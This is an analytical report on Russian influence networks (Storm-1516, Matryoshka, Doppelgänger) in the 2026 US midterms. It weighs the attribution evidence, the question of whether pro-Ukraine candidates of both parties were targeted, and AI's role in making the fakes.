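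Sadowski and Wahlstrom also warn that separate groups often produce similar material because they are reacting to the same events, and less often because they are coordinating. The accusation against Russia described a single campaign. All three networks attacked Democrats in September or October 2026, but they could have done so without a common plan if each operator knew which party Moscow wanted to lose.

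### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers often notice the production style first. Operators tend to reuse a format, such as a supposed witness speaking straight to the camera or a short news clip with a stolen logo. But style is also the easiest thing to copy, since researchers publish examples to warn people. A familiar style is a good reason to investigate further but weak evidence by itself of who was behind it.

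Shared accounts and websites are harder to fake. If a site that carries a new fake also carried older ones, the same people probably published both. For instance, CheckFirst's *NOISE WITHOUT EFFECT* (2026) identified at least 72 sites linked to Storm-1516 in November and December 2025. It found attacks on Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, on 56 of the network's domains, and 17 had hosted fake news sites aimed at the French municipal elections. This is good evidence of a common operator, although an owner can sell a domain to someone else. It is not enough to show which country the operator works for.

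Researchers also track the influencers who amplified earlier fakes. If the same few accounts pick up a new video within hours, its maker probably has access to the same distribution network. But influencers can have several clients. The Gnida Project's *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience* found that the accounts that usually spread Storm-1516's stories promoted a Russian attack drone in January 2026. The project's *Disinformation update* reported that REST Media, an anonymous outlet with links to the Russian military channel Rybar, had long used the same accounts. Both clients had Russian connections, so amplification by these accounts is better evidence that a video is Russian than that Storm-1516 made it.

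A payment is stronger evidence of Russian involvement than a repost. A man in Massachusetts told CNN that Simeon Boikov, a Russian propagandist living in Russia's consulate in Sydney, had offered him $100 to post a video, according to another Gnida Project *Disinformation update*. A second source confirmed to CNN that Boikov had paid the man several times, but the public evidence does not show who, if anyone, gave Boikov the money.

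Leaked or seized documents can fill that gap because they may contain names, budgets and instructions. If genuine, they are the best public evidence about who runs an operation. They also go out of date quickly. A contract from 2023 can show that a company once worked for the Russian government, but not that the government approved a particular post three years later.

For that, investigators would usually need secret intelligence, which outsiders cannot check.

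Researchers have tried to make this kind of judgement more systematic. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Pamment, Heap and colleagues, 2026) tested an attribution framework on real Russian cases for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. In the midterms, however, researchers mostly gave the public short verdicts such as "likely" or "high confidence", and two organisations may not mean the same thing by them.

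### Storm-1516

Storm-1516 has been active since at least late 2023. Its operators typically stage a video in which a supposed victim or whistleblower makes a false accusation. They publish it through an obscure account or a fake news site, and influencers then spread it. A *Bloomberg* investigation in April 2026 called the network the Kremlin's "most powerful covert weapon" in the information war, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026).

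In 2024 the network made the fake video of someone tearing up Trump ballots. It also made one in which a supposed Haitian immigrant said he would vote many times for Kamala Harris, a claim that PolitiFact gave its worst rating. In October it used another video to falsely accuse Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, of abusing a student. The man in the video used the name of a real former student at the school where Walz had taught. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the real man said it was "obviously not me" and that Walz had never taught him.

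The network used a similar trick in Germany. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, describes a deepfake video in which a former adviser to Marcus Faber, the pro-Ukraine chairman of the German parliament's defence committee, appeared to claim falsely that Faber was a Russian agent. In 2026 the network was active against Pashinyan in Armenia, and Meduza has also reported on accusations that it meddled in Hungary and France.

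Reports differ somewhat on who runs Storm-1516. In 2024 Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University concluded that it belonged to a "common structure" with the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation, according to Defense One's *How a Kremlin-linked group is trying to sway American votes*. Among other evidence, they found that the accounts spreading the two groups' stories overlapped heavily and that both groups had hired West African actors to play Black Americans. PolitiFact ties the foundation to the Internet Research Agency, which was Yevgeny Prigozhin's company in St Petersburg. More recent reports, including Meduza's, link Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence.

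Both could be right. Prigozhin died in August 2023, and an intelligence service could have taken over or hired some of his people. The disagreement leaves the chain of command uncertain, but the network would be Russian either way. Newswav's *Pro-Kremlin actors launch large scale disinformation campaign targeting Armenia's elections* reports that Germany's foreign intelligence service (the BND) and the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation (Viginum) also describe Storm-1516 as Russian.

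### The false videos about James Talarico

Talarico taught at a middle school in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013. In two videos, a man using the name of one of his former pupils falsely accused him of sexual assault. The real pupil told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. He thought someone had used pictures and posts from his Facebook account to make the video.

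The claim spread in these steps, mostly as NPR reconstructed them:

1. In September, someone created an X account in the former pupil's name. It gained few followers.
2. On 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas, the account posted the two videos.
3. A group of 15 accounts, which Linvill flagged as bots, shared the post immediately.
4. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings put one of the videos in new posts of their own.
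5. Other accounts then pushed those posts at politicians and journalists by sharing them in replies.
6. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones. The other two had taken down their posts.

The original account offers little evidence of who was responsible. Its profile gave the United States as its location, but X warned that the account might be using a proxy to disguise where it was. X listed Romania as the country where the user had signed up, according to a PolitiFact article reprinted in Ravitch (2026), *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake*. None of this points to Russia. It suggests only that somebody was hiding, as a dishonest American campaign worker would also have done.

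The 15 bots show that the launch was organised, since 15 strangers are very unlikely to have found a new account with few followers at the same moment. But many people can buy or build bots, so the bots don't show who organised it.

The three large accounts are the strongest link to Storm-1516, because researchers say all three had amplified its earlier stories. Linvill made the same argument in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press article, saying that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the network's older content. The main weakness is that one of the three had advertised for paid partnerships on X, so someone other than Storm-1516 could have hired it. But it would be a considerable coincidence if all three had picked up an unrelated video on the same day.

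The style also fits the network's earlier work. The Walz and Talarico fakes both impersonated a real person from a school where the candidate, a Democrat, had taught, and had that person falsely accuse him. Both appeared about two weeks before an election. Linvill told PolitiFact that the network had used a paid West African actor against Walz. For the Talarico fake, the makers had instead generated a real man's likeness, probably with AI. The replies to politicians and journalists are weaker evidence, because anyone who wants attention on X might use them.

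The suspensions do little to show who ran the accounts. X told the Associated Press that the users had broken its rules, which domestic trolls could also have done.

Clemson's reasoning is fairly easy to follow, because Linvill explained the bots, the influencers and the resemblance to older videos. Graphika's public verdict was firmer. On 21 October it assessed "with high confidence" that Storm-1516 had made the videos, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). NPR reports Graphika's view that the videos were probably AI-made, but not how Graphika linked them to Storm-1516. Alethea's part is less clear. Meduza, citing NBC News, lists it with Graphika and Clemson as having identified the network, whereas NPR cites it only for how many people had viewed a video. YAC News names the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank,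 as the third group.

Experts also differed in how certain they were. In PolitiFact's report, Linvill attributed the video to Storm-1516 without qualification, while the Associated Press wrote six days later that it was "likely" from that network. Hany Farid, a deepfake expert at Dartmouth College, told the Associated Press that the video was probably AI-generated and was consistent with earlier campaigns released close to an election. Farid's claim is much weaker than an attribution, because many people release smears close to an election.

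The combined evidence makes Storm-1516 by far the most likely source. An imitator would have had to copy its format, arrange the bots and recruit three of its usual influencers within about half a day. There is no comparable public evidence about who in Russia approved the videos, if anyone had to.

The Associated Press article also covers a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. It used photographs of a former intern, who said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". Linvill thought this was probably Storm-1516 as well. The style of a fake newscast would fit Matryoshka equally well, so this attribution depends more on which accounts shared it.

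### Matryoshka

Matryoshka, which some researchers call Storm-1679, is the bot network that uses the logos of real news outlets. According to Sadowski and Wahlstrom, it emerged after the 2022 invasion to support the Russian war effort and took over from an older operation, Secondary Infektion, which has since gone quiet.

It has been active in elections since 2024. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* lists the French and American elections of that year, the German federal election of 2025, and the 2026 elections in Sweden and German states. Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* describes it and the Foundation to Battle Injustice attacking Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, at the same time. Given Sadowski and Wahlstrom's warning, a shared target is weak evidence that the two coordinated.

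In the US midterms, Bot Blocker attributed the celebrity deepfakes to Matryoshka, and Graphika attributed the September videos about Democratic Senate candidates to the same network. InternetUA reports that Graphika also found fabricated corruption allegations against Democratic senators Cory Booker and John Hickenlooper. In October, posts from the network promoted a baseless theory that Democrats were behind an attempt to hijack a flight to Tel Aviv.

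Matryoshka is easy to recognise because its operators repeat themselves. ISD examined 269 of the network's posts about the German state elections and found recycled stories and formats, little adaptation to local politics, and basic production errors. The same repetition would make the network easy to imitate with a news logo, a false quotation and some bots.

Even a confident attribution to Matryoshka doesn't identify who runs the network. According to The Insider, France's Viginum linked false stories about Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, to Matryoshka with a high degree of confidence, meaning that the stories belong with the network's earlier work. Alliance4Europe calls the operation Russian in the title of its report but says the identities of the people running it are unknown. ISD calls it a Russian operation "aligned with the Kremlin", a cautious way of saying that it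 does what Moscow would want.

The public case that Matryoshka is Russian is mostly circumstantial. The strongest evidence is its choice of targets. An operator with no connection to Russia would have little reason to spend years attacking governments and candidates in Moldova, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, each time on themes that suit Moscow. Matryoshka is probably Russian, but the public evidence does not show that the Kremlin ordered it.

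### Doppelgänger and the posts about Israel

Doppelgänger has the best documented operator of the three, because the US findings about Social Design Agency and Structura trace it to Russia's Presidential Administration. The EU has also sanctioned both companies. Leaked Social Design Agency documents analysed by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency show that France, Germany, Israel and America were standing targets, grouped under the abbreviation "FGIA".

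Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) attributes a new set of posts to Doppelgänger with high confidence. More than 50 fake personas on X posted in three synchronised waves between 7 and 9 October. Some posed as Israelis writing in English, and others as French voters. Their main message for Americans was that bipartisan support for Israel was collapsing and that Democrats had turned against Israel. In 2024, the network's personas had instead posed as conservative Americans who opposed aid to Ukraine.

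Each persona posted only once. More than 1,000 other accounts then replied to popular posts about politics, news and sport by quoting the personas' posts without adding any text. Alethea calls this "Invisible Ink" because the replies contain no words for keyword-monitoring tools to find. The company estimated that the accounts had produced at least 150,000 of these quotations. Every amplifier account it sampled was created within the same eight and a half hours on 5 October.

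Many of the original posts linked to imitations of the Israeli site Walla! or of the French publications *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*. The links led first to a throwaway address, then to a page that hides the destination from unwanted visitors, and then through a redirect server to the fake site. One fake Walla! article claimed that 19 Democratic senators had proposed sanctions over Israeli settlement building.

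Alethea based its attribution on four similarities to Doppelgänger's earlier work:

- **The amplification.** The company had documented the same Invisible Ink technique in 2024, but anyone who read its research could have copied it.
- **The redirects.** Researchers had repeatedly found such chains in Doppelgänger's operations, though commercial vendors sell similar tools, as Alethea itself points out.
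- **The imitated outlets.** Doppelgänger had cloned all three before, and for Walla! and *Le Point* the operators had merely changed the ending of the web address.
- **The registrations.** Somebody registered the two French addresses seven seconds apart on 12 May 2025 and the Israeli one 90 minutes later. This is strong evidence that one operator set up all three, but it does not reveal who that was.

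Together, these pieces of evidence are much more convincing than any one alone. An imitator would have had to prepare the sites 17 months in advance, choose targets that match the leaked documents, and use the sites to spread Russian arguments. One fake French article claimed that President Macron had "admitted" that Europe had lost its industrial edge because it lost cheap Russian gas.

Alethea also notes that the first wave fell on 7 October, Vladimir Putin's birthday. This is very weak evidence of Russian involvement, because the date was also the third anniversary of the Hamas attack on Israel, an obvious time for posts about Israel.

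The accounts' apparent location was again misleading. X's location labels placed most of the amplifiers in Turkey, but the labels show where an account connects from, which users can mask. Alethea found no evidence of Turkish involvement and considered it highly unlikely, because the network also posted stories hostile to Turkey. A few older accounts came from India, Singapore and Hong Kong, which suggests that the operator had bought them.

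It is less certain that this wave was mainly about the midterms. Israel was due to vote on 27 October, and the posts supposedly written by Israelis linked to articles in Hebrew, which few American voters can read. The same material could have served both elections. InternetUA reported that US officials had confirmed that Russian campaigns had become more active in the United States, Israel and France. The posts were mostly about Democrats as a party, so they are better evidence of Russian activity against Democrats than of a campaign against candidates who supported Ukraine.

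### How the attributions could be wrong

Someone else could plausibly have imitated a Russian operation in a single video, but imitation is less likely when similar activity appears in several countries. Graphika reported on 23 October that the Russian operations active in the midterms had also targeted elections that year in France, Germany and elsewhere, according to NPR. The operations had used AI-generated audio and impersonated politicians, celebrities and news outlets. Linvill told NPR that they had done much the same in "half a dozen other countries" in six months.

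An American who wanted to hurt Talarico might copy a Russian video, but would have no reason to spend months attacking politicians in Armenia or Germany. The networks are therefore hard to explain as an American invention. A copycat could still be behind some individual cases, which is why the links between accounts matter so much in the Talarico case.

A shared mistake among researchers is harder to rule out. Linvill is a main source for NPR, the Associated Press and PolitiFact, and PolitiFact also relied on NewsGuard for details of the original account. The research groups use the same name for the network and much of the same published record of its earlier fakes. If someone had wrongly added a group of influencers to that record in 2024, several teams could have repeated the error in 2026.

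Intelligence services and social media companies can provide a better check. An intelligence service such as the BND may have secret sources, so its view that Storm-1516 is Russian need not depend on American researchers. Social media companies can see login and payment records that outsiders cannot. X attributed some of the 13,000 accounts it removed in October to a Russian operation, but InternetUA's report does not identify that operation, so the removals cannot confirm any of the attributions here.

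Some of the researchers also work for companies with a commercial interest in their findings. Alethea's *Storm-1516*, a 2025 case study, labels the operation with the kinds of corporate executive who might worry about a similar one. The web page for Graphika's *Same Schmitz, Different Day* includes an invitation to see how the company can help the reader's team. A frightening Russian operation is good advertising for both companies, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger. They have less reason to name the wrong country, since a rival could embarrass them by exposing the mistake.

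Graphika has also published findings that made Russia look less important. After viral posts claimed that Ukrainian drone strikes on data centres had silenced Russian-run accounts in several Western political communities, including Trump's supporters, the company found no notable change in those communities. It has reported on pro-China accounts that targeted the midterms too, so it does not blame Russia for everything. Clemson University, which does not depend on selling threat monitoring, also named Storm-1516.

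The US government could have settled some of these doubts with a public statement like the one about the fake ballot video in 2024. In *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we'll fund out if it worked*, Shalev (2026) had found no similar statement about the 2026 material from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or CISA by the night before the election. CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico and Brown videos.

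## Were pro-Ukraine candidates of both parties targeted?

The Centre said that Russia had tried to discredit supporters of Ukraine among both Democrats and Republicans. This is the most distinctive part of its accusation, and it has the weakest public evidence. Researchers have named several Democrats whom Russian networks attacked, but no Republican appears in their main published findings.

### Accounts of the same round table

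Reporters who covered the round table on 21 October differed on whom Russia was targeting. Landay described a campaign against Democrats running in the midterms and mentioned no Republican targets. Matishak wrote that Moscow was trying to harm the Democratic Party, and mentioned Ukraine only as a wedge issue. The headline of DiMolfetta's article names "Democrats and Ukraine supporters", which leaves open whether any of the Ukraine supporters were Republicans. NPR reported that the lawmakers had seen a classified report showing that Russia "opposes" candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine.

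Politico put the most stress on both parties. Several outlets then retold its article for readers in Ukraine and Russia, with different degrees of certainty:

- UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, wrote that Russia was preparing a campaign and that politicians who support Ukraine might come under attack.
- InternetUA wrote that the campaign had already stepped up, but that the lawmakers only supposed both parties might be targets.
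- Meduza wrote that the lawmakers believed Russia "could target" both.
- Vlasti.net wrote that Russia had launched a campaign to undermine Democrats and Republicans who support Ukraine, and that any such politician was in its sights.
- H.ua, a Ukrainian news digest, wrote that the campaign aimed to discredit Ukraine's supporters regardless of party.

These versions cannot all accurately reflect Politico's report. But NPR does not credit Politico for its version, so it is unlikely that Politico or a translator invented the mention of both parties. The lawmakers probably did say something about Republicans who support Ukraine, but it is unclear whether they were describing an attack or an attitude.

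The changes in wording do not look like deliberate exaggeration. H.ua listed two Ukrainian reports on Politico's article as its sources, so its version was at least third-hand. It strengthened the claim about Republicans but weakened another, writing that Moscow was "probably" using AI, whereas vlasti.net reported that Warner had stated this as fact, citing the intelligence report.

### Opposing a candidate and attacking one

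NPR's word "opposes" describes a preference, and Russia can want a senator to lose without acting on it. Moscow almost certainly opposes Republicans who vote for aid to Ukraine, and that conclusion doesn't require a classified report. Zakharova's complaint about an "anti-Russian consensus" in Congress covered both parties.

Meduza's "could target" is a forecast, which an analyst can make by reasoning from Russia's preferences and past conduct. It could be a sensible warning even if Russia never attacked a Republican.

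The Centre's claim about what Russia did needs evidence of Russian conduct, such as a fake video about a named Republican that researchers can link to a Russian network. None of the accounts of the round table quotes Warner or Himes as saying that such evidence existed. Warner's quoted words on the subject were that Russia was "going after Democrats".

In October 2024, reporters had also gone beyond what officials said. The officials declined to say which supporters of Ukraine Russia was targeting, but an article that Fortune published added that the effort was likely meant to hurt Democrats and "centrist Republicans", which was a reasonable guess.

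In the same 2024 briefing, officials told reporters that China had targeted candidates from both parties because of their positions on matters such as support for Taiwan, and that Chinese operatives had focused on "tens" of races. The officials did not describe Russia's targets. This is weak evidence that they had not seen Russia target pro-Ukraine candidates of both parties, since they may have had other reasons to keep quiet about Russia.

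### The documented targets

The table below lists the people whom researchers or news outlets have connected to a Russian network. It shows their records on Ukraine using the Senate's vote of 23 April 2024 on a package that contained about $61 billion for Ukraine, along with money for Israel and Taiwan.

| Target | Party and race | Record on Ukraine | Network | Subject of the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
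| James Talarico | Democrat, Senate, Texas | No vote in Congress | Storm-1516 | Sexual assault |
| Jon Ossoff | Democrat, Senate, Georgia | Voted for the 2024 package | Matryoshka | One or more of the themes in the September videos |
| Sherrod Brown | Democrat, Senate, Ohio | Voted for the 2024 package | Storm-1516 (probable) | Sexual assault |
| Troy Jackson | Democrat, Senate, Maine | No vote in Congress | Storm-1516 (weakly supported) | Threats to staff |
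| Cory Booker and John Hickenlooper | Democratic senators | Voted for the 2024 package | Matryoshka | Corruption |
| Senate candidates in Ohio, North Carolina, Maine, New Hampshire, Alaska, Michigan, Texas and Iowa | Democrats | Varies | Matryoshka | One or more of the themes in the September videos |

The entry for Jackson is the least certain. Lead Stories' *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026) showed that the video, which an X account posted on 28 October, was fabricated. The station's manager confirmed that the station had not made or aired the report, but Lead Stories did not say who was responsible. YAC News, an activist site, linked the video to Storm-1516 in *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). The format offers some support for that link, because the fake about Brown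 also put false words into a local station's newscast.

The table does not rely on Warner's remark about fake advertisements, because Americans make them too. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an AI-generated advertisement, made by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, in which Talarico appeared to speak to the camera.

The table only partly supports the description "pro-Ukraine candidates". Ossoff, Brown, Booker and Hickenlooper had all voted for aid, but so had 31 Republican senators and nearly every Democrat, so the vote does little to explain why Russia would pick these four. Talarico and Jackson had never had a vote on it in Congress. They may well support Ukraine, but their records seem unlikely to have drawn Russia's attention. The more obvious thing they had in common was a close race for a Republican-held seat.

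Little of the material was about Ukraine. According to NV, the September videos were about corruption, antisemitism, and gay and transgender rights. The Storm-1516 videos accused candidates of abuse or violence, the celebrity deepfakes told people not to vote for Democrats, and the Doppelgänger posts were about Israel.

This is not evidence against Ukraine as the motive. Linvill told NPR that it is "hard to persuade anybody of anything", and that operators do better by reinforcing beliefs people already hold. They look for anything that makes a candidate seem degenerate, corrupt or incapable. Few Texans would change their vote over a senator's position on missiles for Kyiv, and a false accusation of abuse might sway more of them. But posts that never mention Ukraine also cannot confirm that it was the motive. That conclusion has to rest on intelligence about the operators' instructions or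 on reasoning about what Moscow wants.

Maine comes closest to a natural test of whether Russia chose targets by party or by support for Ukraine. Jackson's opponent, Republican Senator Susan Collins, had voted for the 2024 package, so she was an obvious target if support for Ukraine was the criterion. But Graphika found Matryoshka attacking the Democratic side in Maine in September, and the fake about Jackson followed in October. Both would have helped Collins keep her seat. This is what one would expect from an operator who cared mainly about which party won, though it is only one state, and an attack on Collins may have gone unnoticed.

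Graphika's September findings covered candidates in nine states, all of them Democrats. If Matryoshka had chosen among Ukraine's supporters without regard to party, and a third of those available were Republicans, the chance that all nine targets would be Democrats is (2/3)⁹, or about 3%. If Russia meant only one target in ten to be a Republican, the chance is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that each target was chosen independently. That is surely wrong, since a single instruction to attack Democrats would account for all nine. The figures make a campaign that ignored party look unlikely, but they are compatible with one that attacked a few Republicans.

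### What the agencies concluded about 2022

The 2022 midterms are the best precedent because the agencies saw the same motive and later published their conclusions, in a declassified assessment that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in December 2023. According to the Wall Street Journal's summary, quoted in Political Wire (2023), the Russian government and its proxies tried to denigrate the Democratic Party and undermine voters' confidence. The operation "most likely sought to weaken U.S. support for Ukraine".

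So in 2022 the agencies thought Russia had attacked one party, the Democrats, to pursue an aim concerning Ukraine. They were more certain of the attack than of its purpose. The Journal's summary states the attack as fact but qualifies the purpose with "most likely".

Russian influence operations also used the issue of Ukraine directly in 2022. According to the assessment, as quoted in *New report shows how Russia tried to help Republicans in 2022 election* (2023) from Daily Kos, a partisan Democratic site, Russian actors amplified questions about American aid if the balance of power shifted as the vote approached. They evidently saw a link between control of Congress and the flow of weapons. Daily Kos adds that most Republicans still supported Ukraine at the time, so a change of majority threatened aid less clearly than it would later.

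Republicans featured in the 2022 operation as its audience. According to AllSides' *China, Russia, Iran tried to meddle in 2022 midterms* (2023), Russia sought to agitate conservatives. The word "target" can refer either to the person a message attacks or to the people meant to see it, so a claim that Russia "targeted" both Democrats and Republicans might describe smears against Democrats written for Republican voters. The lawmakers spoke on 21 October about AI helping Russia to target Americans, so both senses were in use in the same conversation. It would be easy to confuse them, though there is no direct evidence that anyone did.

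### From a motive about Ukraine to attacks on Democrats

The difference between the parties on Ukraine aid could help explain why a Russian government angry about the aid would spare Republicans who voted for it. When the House voted on Ukraine aid as a separate bill on 20 April 2024, all 210 Democrats who voted supported it, while Republicans split 101 in favour and 112 against. If members elected in 2026 voted the same way, each Democrat replaced by a Republican would reduce support for aid by about half a vote on average.

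Defeating a pro-Ukraine Republican in November would usually achieve much less. A Democrat would take the seat and would probably vote for aid as well, and the Democrats would be one seat closer to a majority. A Russian operator who understood this would attack Collins in Maine only if he cared more about punishing her than about the result.

Control of the chamber matters even more than single votes, because the majority's leaders decide which bills come to the floor and can hold up a bill that has bipartisan support. The Senate passed its aid package in February 2024, but House Republican leaders did not hold a vote on Ukraine aid until April.

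Attacking Democrats is also easier than attacking pro-Ukraine Republicans. An operator can reuse one message about the Democratic Party in every state, but would have to check how each Republican voted on Ukraine. The operator also needs people willing to spread the message. Conservatives who already distrust Democrats may repeat a smear against one, but it is less clear who would spread a smear against a Republican who supported Ukraine.

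Russia might instead promote candidates who oppose aid. A New York Times article from the 2024 campaign, available on Alethea's website, reported that Russian operatives were preparing to do this and might also back candidates who wanted the United States to pull back from NATO. Such candidates could come from either party, but every House member who voted against the 2024 bill was a Republican, so this approach would also have favoured Republicans.

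Moscow could have reasons to attack pro-Ukraine Republicans. Defeating one in a primary, where a party's own voters choose its candidate, would produce another Republican nominee who might be less friendly to Kyiv, but almost all primaries were over when the documented material appeared in September and October. Moscow might also attack one Republican to frighten others away from supporting aid, or attack both parties to spread distrust.

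A mostly anti-Democratic campaign could have been motivated by Ukraine, but this evidence does not show that it was. A Kremlin that wanted to help Trump's party for other reasons, such as getting sanctions eased, would have attacked the same people in the same races.

### Where the Republican targets could be

The evidence that Republicans were targeted may be classified. The agencies can see instructions and drafts that never reach the public, so the October intelligence report could name Republicans even if no researcher noticed an attack on them. A declassified list of targets would be good evidence for this, as would a Republican candidate's statement that the FBI had given a warning about a Russian operation. Crawford's office accused the two Democrats of selective disclosure but apparently did not mention an attack on a Republican, although that would have been a strong answer to them.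 This counts only slightly against the idea, because classification rules may have prevented the office from mentioning one.

Researchers may also have missed attacks on Republicans. All the candidates in the table were running for the Senate, where the few races get heavy press coverage. Most of the Republicans who voted for Ukraine aid in 2024 sat in the House, and a fake about one of them might have reached only a few thousand people in a single district. Researchers could check by searching their archives of Storm-1516 and Matryoshka posts since the spring primaries for those Republicans' names. They would probably have noticed a prominent attack by accounts they were already watching, but not one from a network they hadn't found.

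X reported that the networks it removed in October had tried to influence opinion about candidates and public figures with differing political views, according to InternetUA. This is the closest thing to public evidence of Republican targets. But X was describing Russian, Chinese and Iranian networks together, and China had already targeted both parties in 2024. If X published the Russian accounts' posts separately, anyone could see whether they attacked Republicans.

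The remaining possibility is that the claim became stronger as people retold it. This is the most likely explanation on present evidence, because NPR wrote "opposes", Meduza wrote "could target", and the claim then became one of a campaign against Ukraine's supporters regardless of party. It is compatible with the other two explanations, since a careless summary can still be true. A full recording or transcript of the round table would show whether Warner and Himes said that Russia had attacked Republicans or only that it wanted them to lose.

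## What did AI add?

Warner and Himes said that AI had sped up the Russian effort and helped operatives target Americans more effectively. The table separates the kinds of work involved in an influence operation, because AI can help with one kind without helping with the others.

| Task | 2026 midterms | Other Russian operations | Claimed or feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making video and audio | Celebrity clips with fake voices; probably the Talarico videos | Cloned voices, swapped faces, generated images | Little beyond what is documented |
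| Writing and translating text | No clear public example | Social media posts, rewritten news articles, invented journalists | Messages fitted to each group of voters |
| Running accounts | Bots, but no public evidence that AI ran them | Software with AI features for spreading posts | AI agents that run a whole campaign |
| Choosing audiences | No public example | Very little | More effective targeting of Americans |
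| Seeding chatbots | Chatbots repeated the false claim about Talarico, perhaps by accident | Mass publishing that chatbots then cite | A Kremlin operation to shape AI models |

### Video and audio

The celebrity clips that Bot Blocker reported in September are the best-documented use of AI in the midterm material. Meduza named Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher among the celebrities. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) gives more detail and credits it to Antibot4Navalny, apparently another name for Bot Blocker.

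The Insider described 16 videos, all with CNN's logo. They appeared in at least eight posts on X on 11 and 12 September, with two videos in each post. The celebrities listed by The Insider include Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker and Christopher Lloyd but not De Niro or Cher, who probably appeared in other clips. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) reports that Bloomberg named De Niro and Cher and also mentioned "scores" of further clips with false allegations about Democratic candidates.

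In most of the 16 videos, a celebrity claimed to have learned something so disturbing about the Democrats that they could no longer vote for the party, then asked viewers to share the clip. The accusations included support for "the Zelensky regime" and, falsely, crimes against children. A few clips attacked individual candidates. One falsely accused Roy Cooper, the Democrat running for the Senate in North Carolina, of wanting to let in millions more immigrants to keep groceries cheap.

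Lautman (2026), in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, wrote that the operators took real footage of the celebrities, manipulated the audio and added the CNN logo. Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, specified that they had cloned the voices, which means using software to imitate a person's voice from recordings. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Shalev quotes Lautman on the logo.

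Matryoshka had used the same technique before. In *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, an article for WIRED, Gilbert described a fake video from February 2025 in which Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, seemed to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD. The network had taken footage of Bourdon discussing a prize from the university's YouTube channel and replaced the voice. By 2026 it was doing this to Hollywood actors, who are more recognisable and have far more recordings to copy.

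Linvill told NPR that a hallmark of Storm-1516's videos is the use of real actors, whose faces the operators use AI to replace with someone else's. AI changes who appears to be speaking, but somebody still has to write a script, find an actor and film the performance.

Copying the former pupil's appearance as well as his name was probably useful against Talarico, because a viewer who looked up photographs of the former pupil would have found a match. Asking the real man still exposed the fake, but most people who see a video on X won't do that.

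Press accounts do not establish whether the operators used AI to put a new face on an actor or to generate the entire witness. With a face swap, they would have needed nearly as much labour as in 2024, but with a fully generated witness they would not have needed an actor or filming.

Russian operations elsewhere have used a wider range of tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a study for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, lists a fake recording of Zelensky talking to his wife about corruption and a network of more than 40 accounts that used text-to-speech software before the 2024 European elections. It also covers invented profile pictures and images of events that never happened, and rates most of the imagery in these operations as medium to low quality.

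### Volume and speed

The most widely quoted evidence on volume comes from a 2025 study of Operation Overload, another name for Matryoshka. Reset Tech, a London nonprofit that tracks disinformation, and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted the distinct videos, pictures, QR codes, fake websites and other items the operation promoted. According to Gilbert, they found 230 between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367 over roughly the same periods.

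Because the second period was shorter, the monthly rate rose more than the total did. The operation went from about 19 items a month to between 65 and 73, roughly three and a half times as many. The range depends on whether the second period lasted nine months or, as the researchers say, eight.

The researchers attributed this "content explosion" to consumer AI tools available free online, and said AI had helped make most of the newer items. Aleksandra Atanasova of Reset Tech told WIRED that the operators did not seem to have any custom tools. The researchers traced some images to Flux AI, a commercial generator, using detection software that gave a 99% likelihood that Flux had made several of them. Flux's developer said it adds metadata that lets platforms recognise generated images, but Atanasova said the images her team reviewed had none.

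AI plausibly caused much of the increase, but the study could not isolate its share. The second period included the American presidential election and the German federal election, when the operators had more reason to publish. They may also have had more money or staff, and the researchers may have become better at finding their work. Counting items also exaggerates the variety, because the operators often pushed a single story through several items in different formats.

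One of the operation's largest activities used little AI. The operation sent up to 170,000 emails asking more than 240 newsrooms, fact-checkers and other recipients to check its own fakes, apparently hoping they would publicise the fakes. The researchers said AI had not written the emails. An ordinary mailing program can send the same text thousands of times.

CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a notice for a webinar about the study, promised "record numbers on all metrics". Its examples are content creation, impersonation and the number of targets, which measure the operators' activity rather than their audience.

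A second 2025 study, *Generative Propaganda*, published in PNAS Nexus, examined text. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues at Clemson University compared the output of DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, before and after it began using a language model to rewrite articles. The site then published more, and on a wider range of subjects. Studying one site over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different operations, but other changes at about the same time could also have contributed to these results. Linvill co-wrote the study, so it is not independent of the Clemson team that attributed the Talarico videos.

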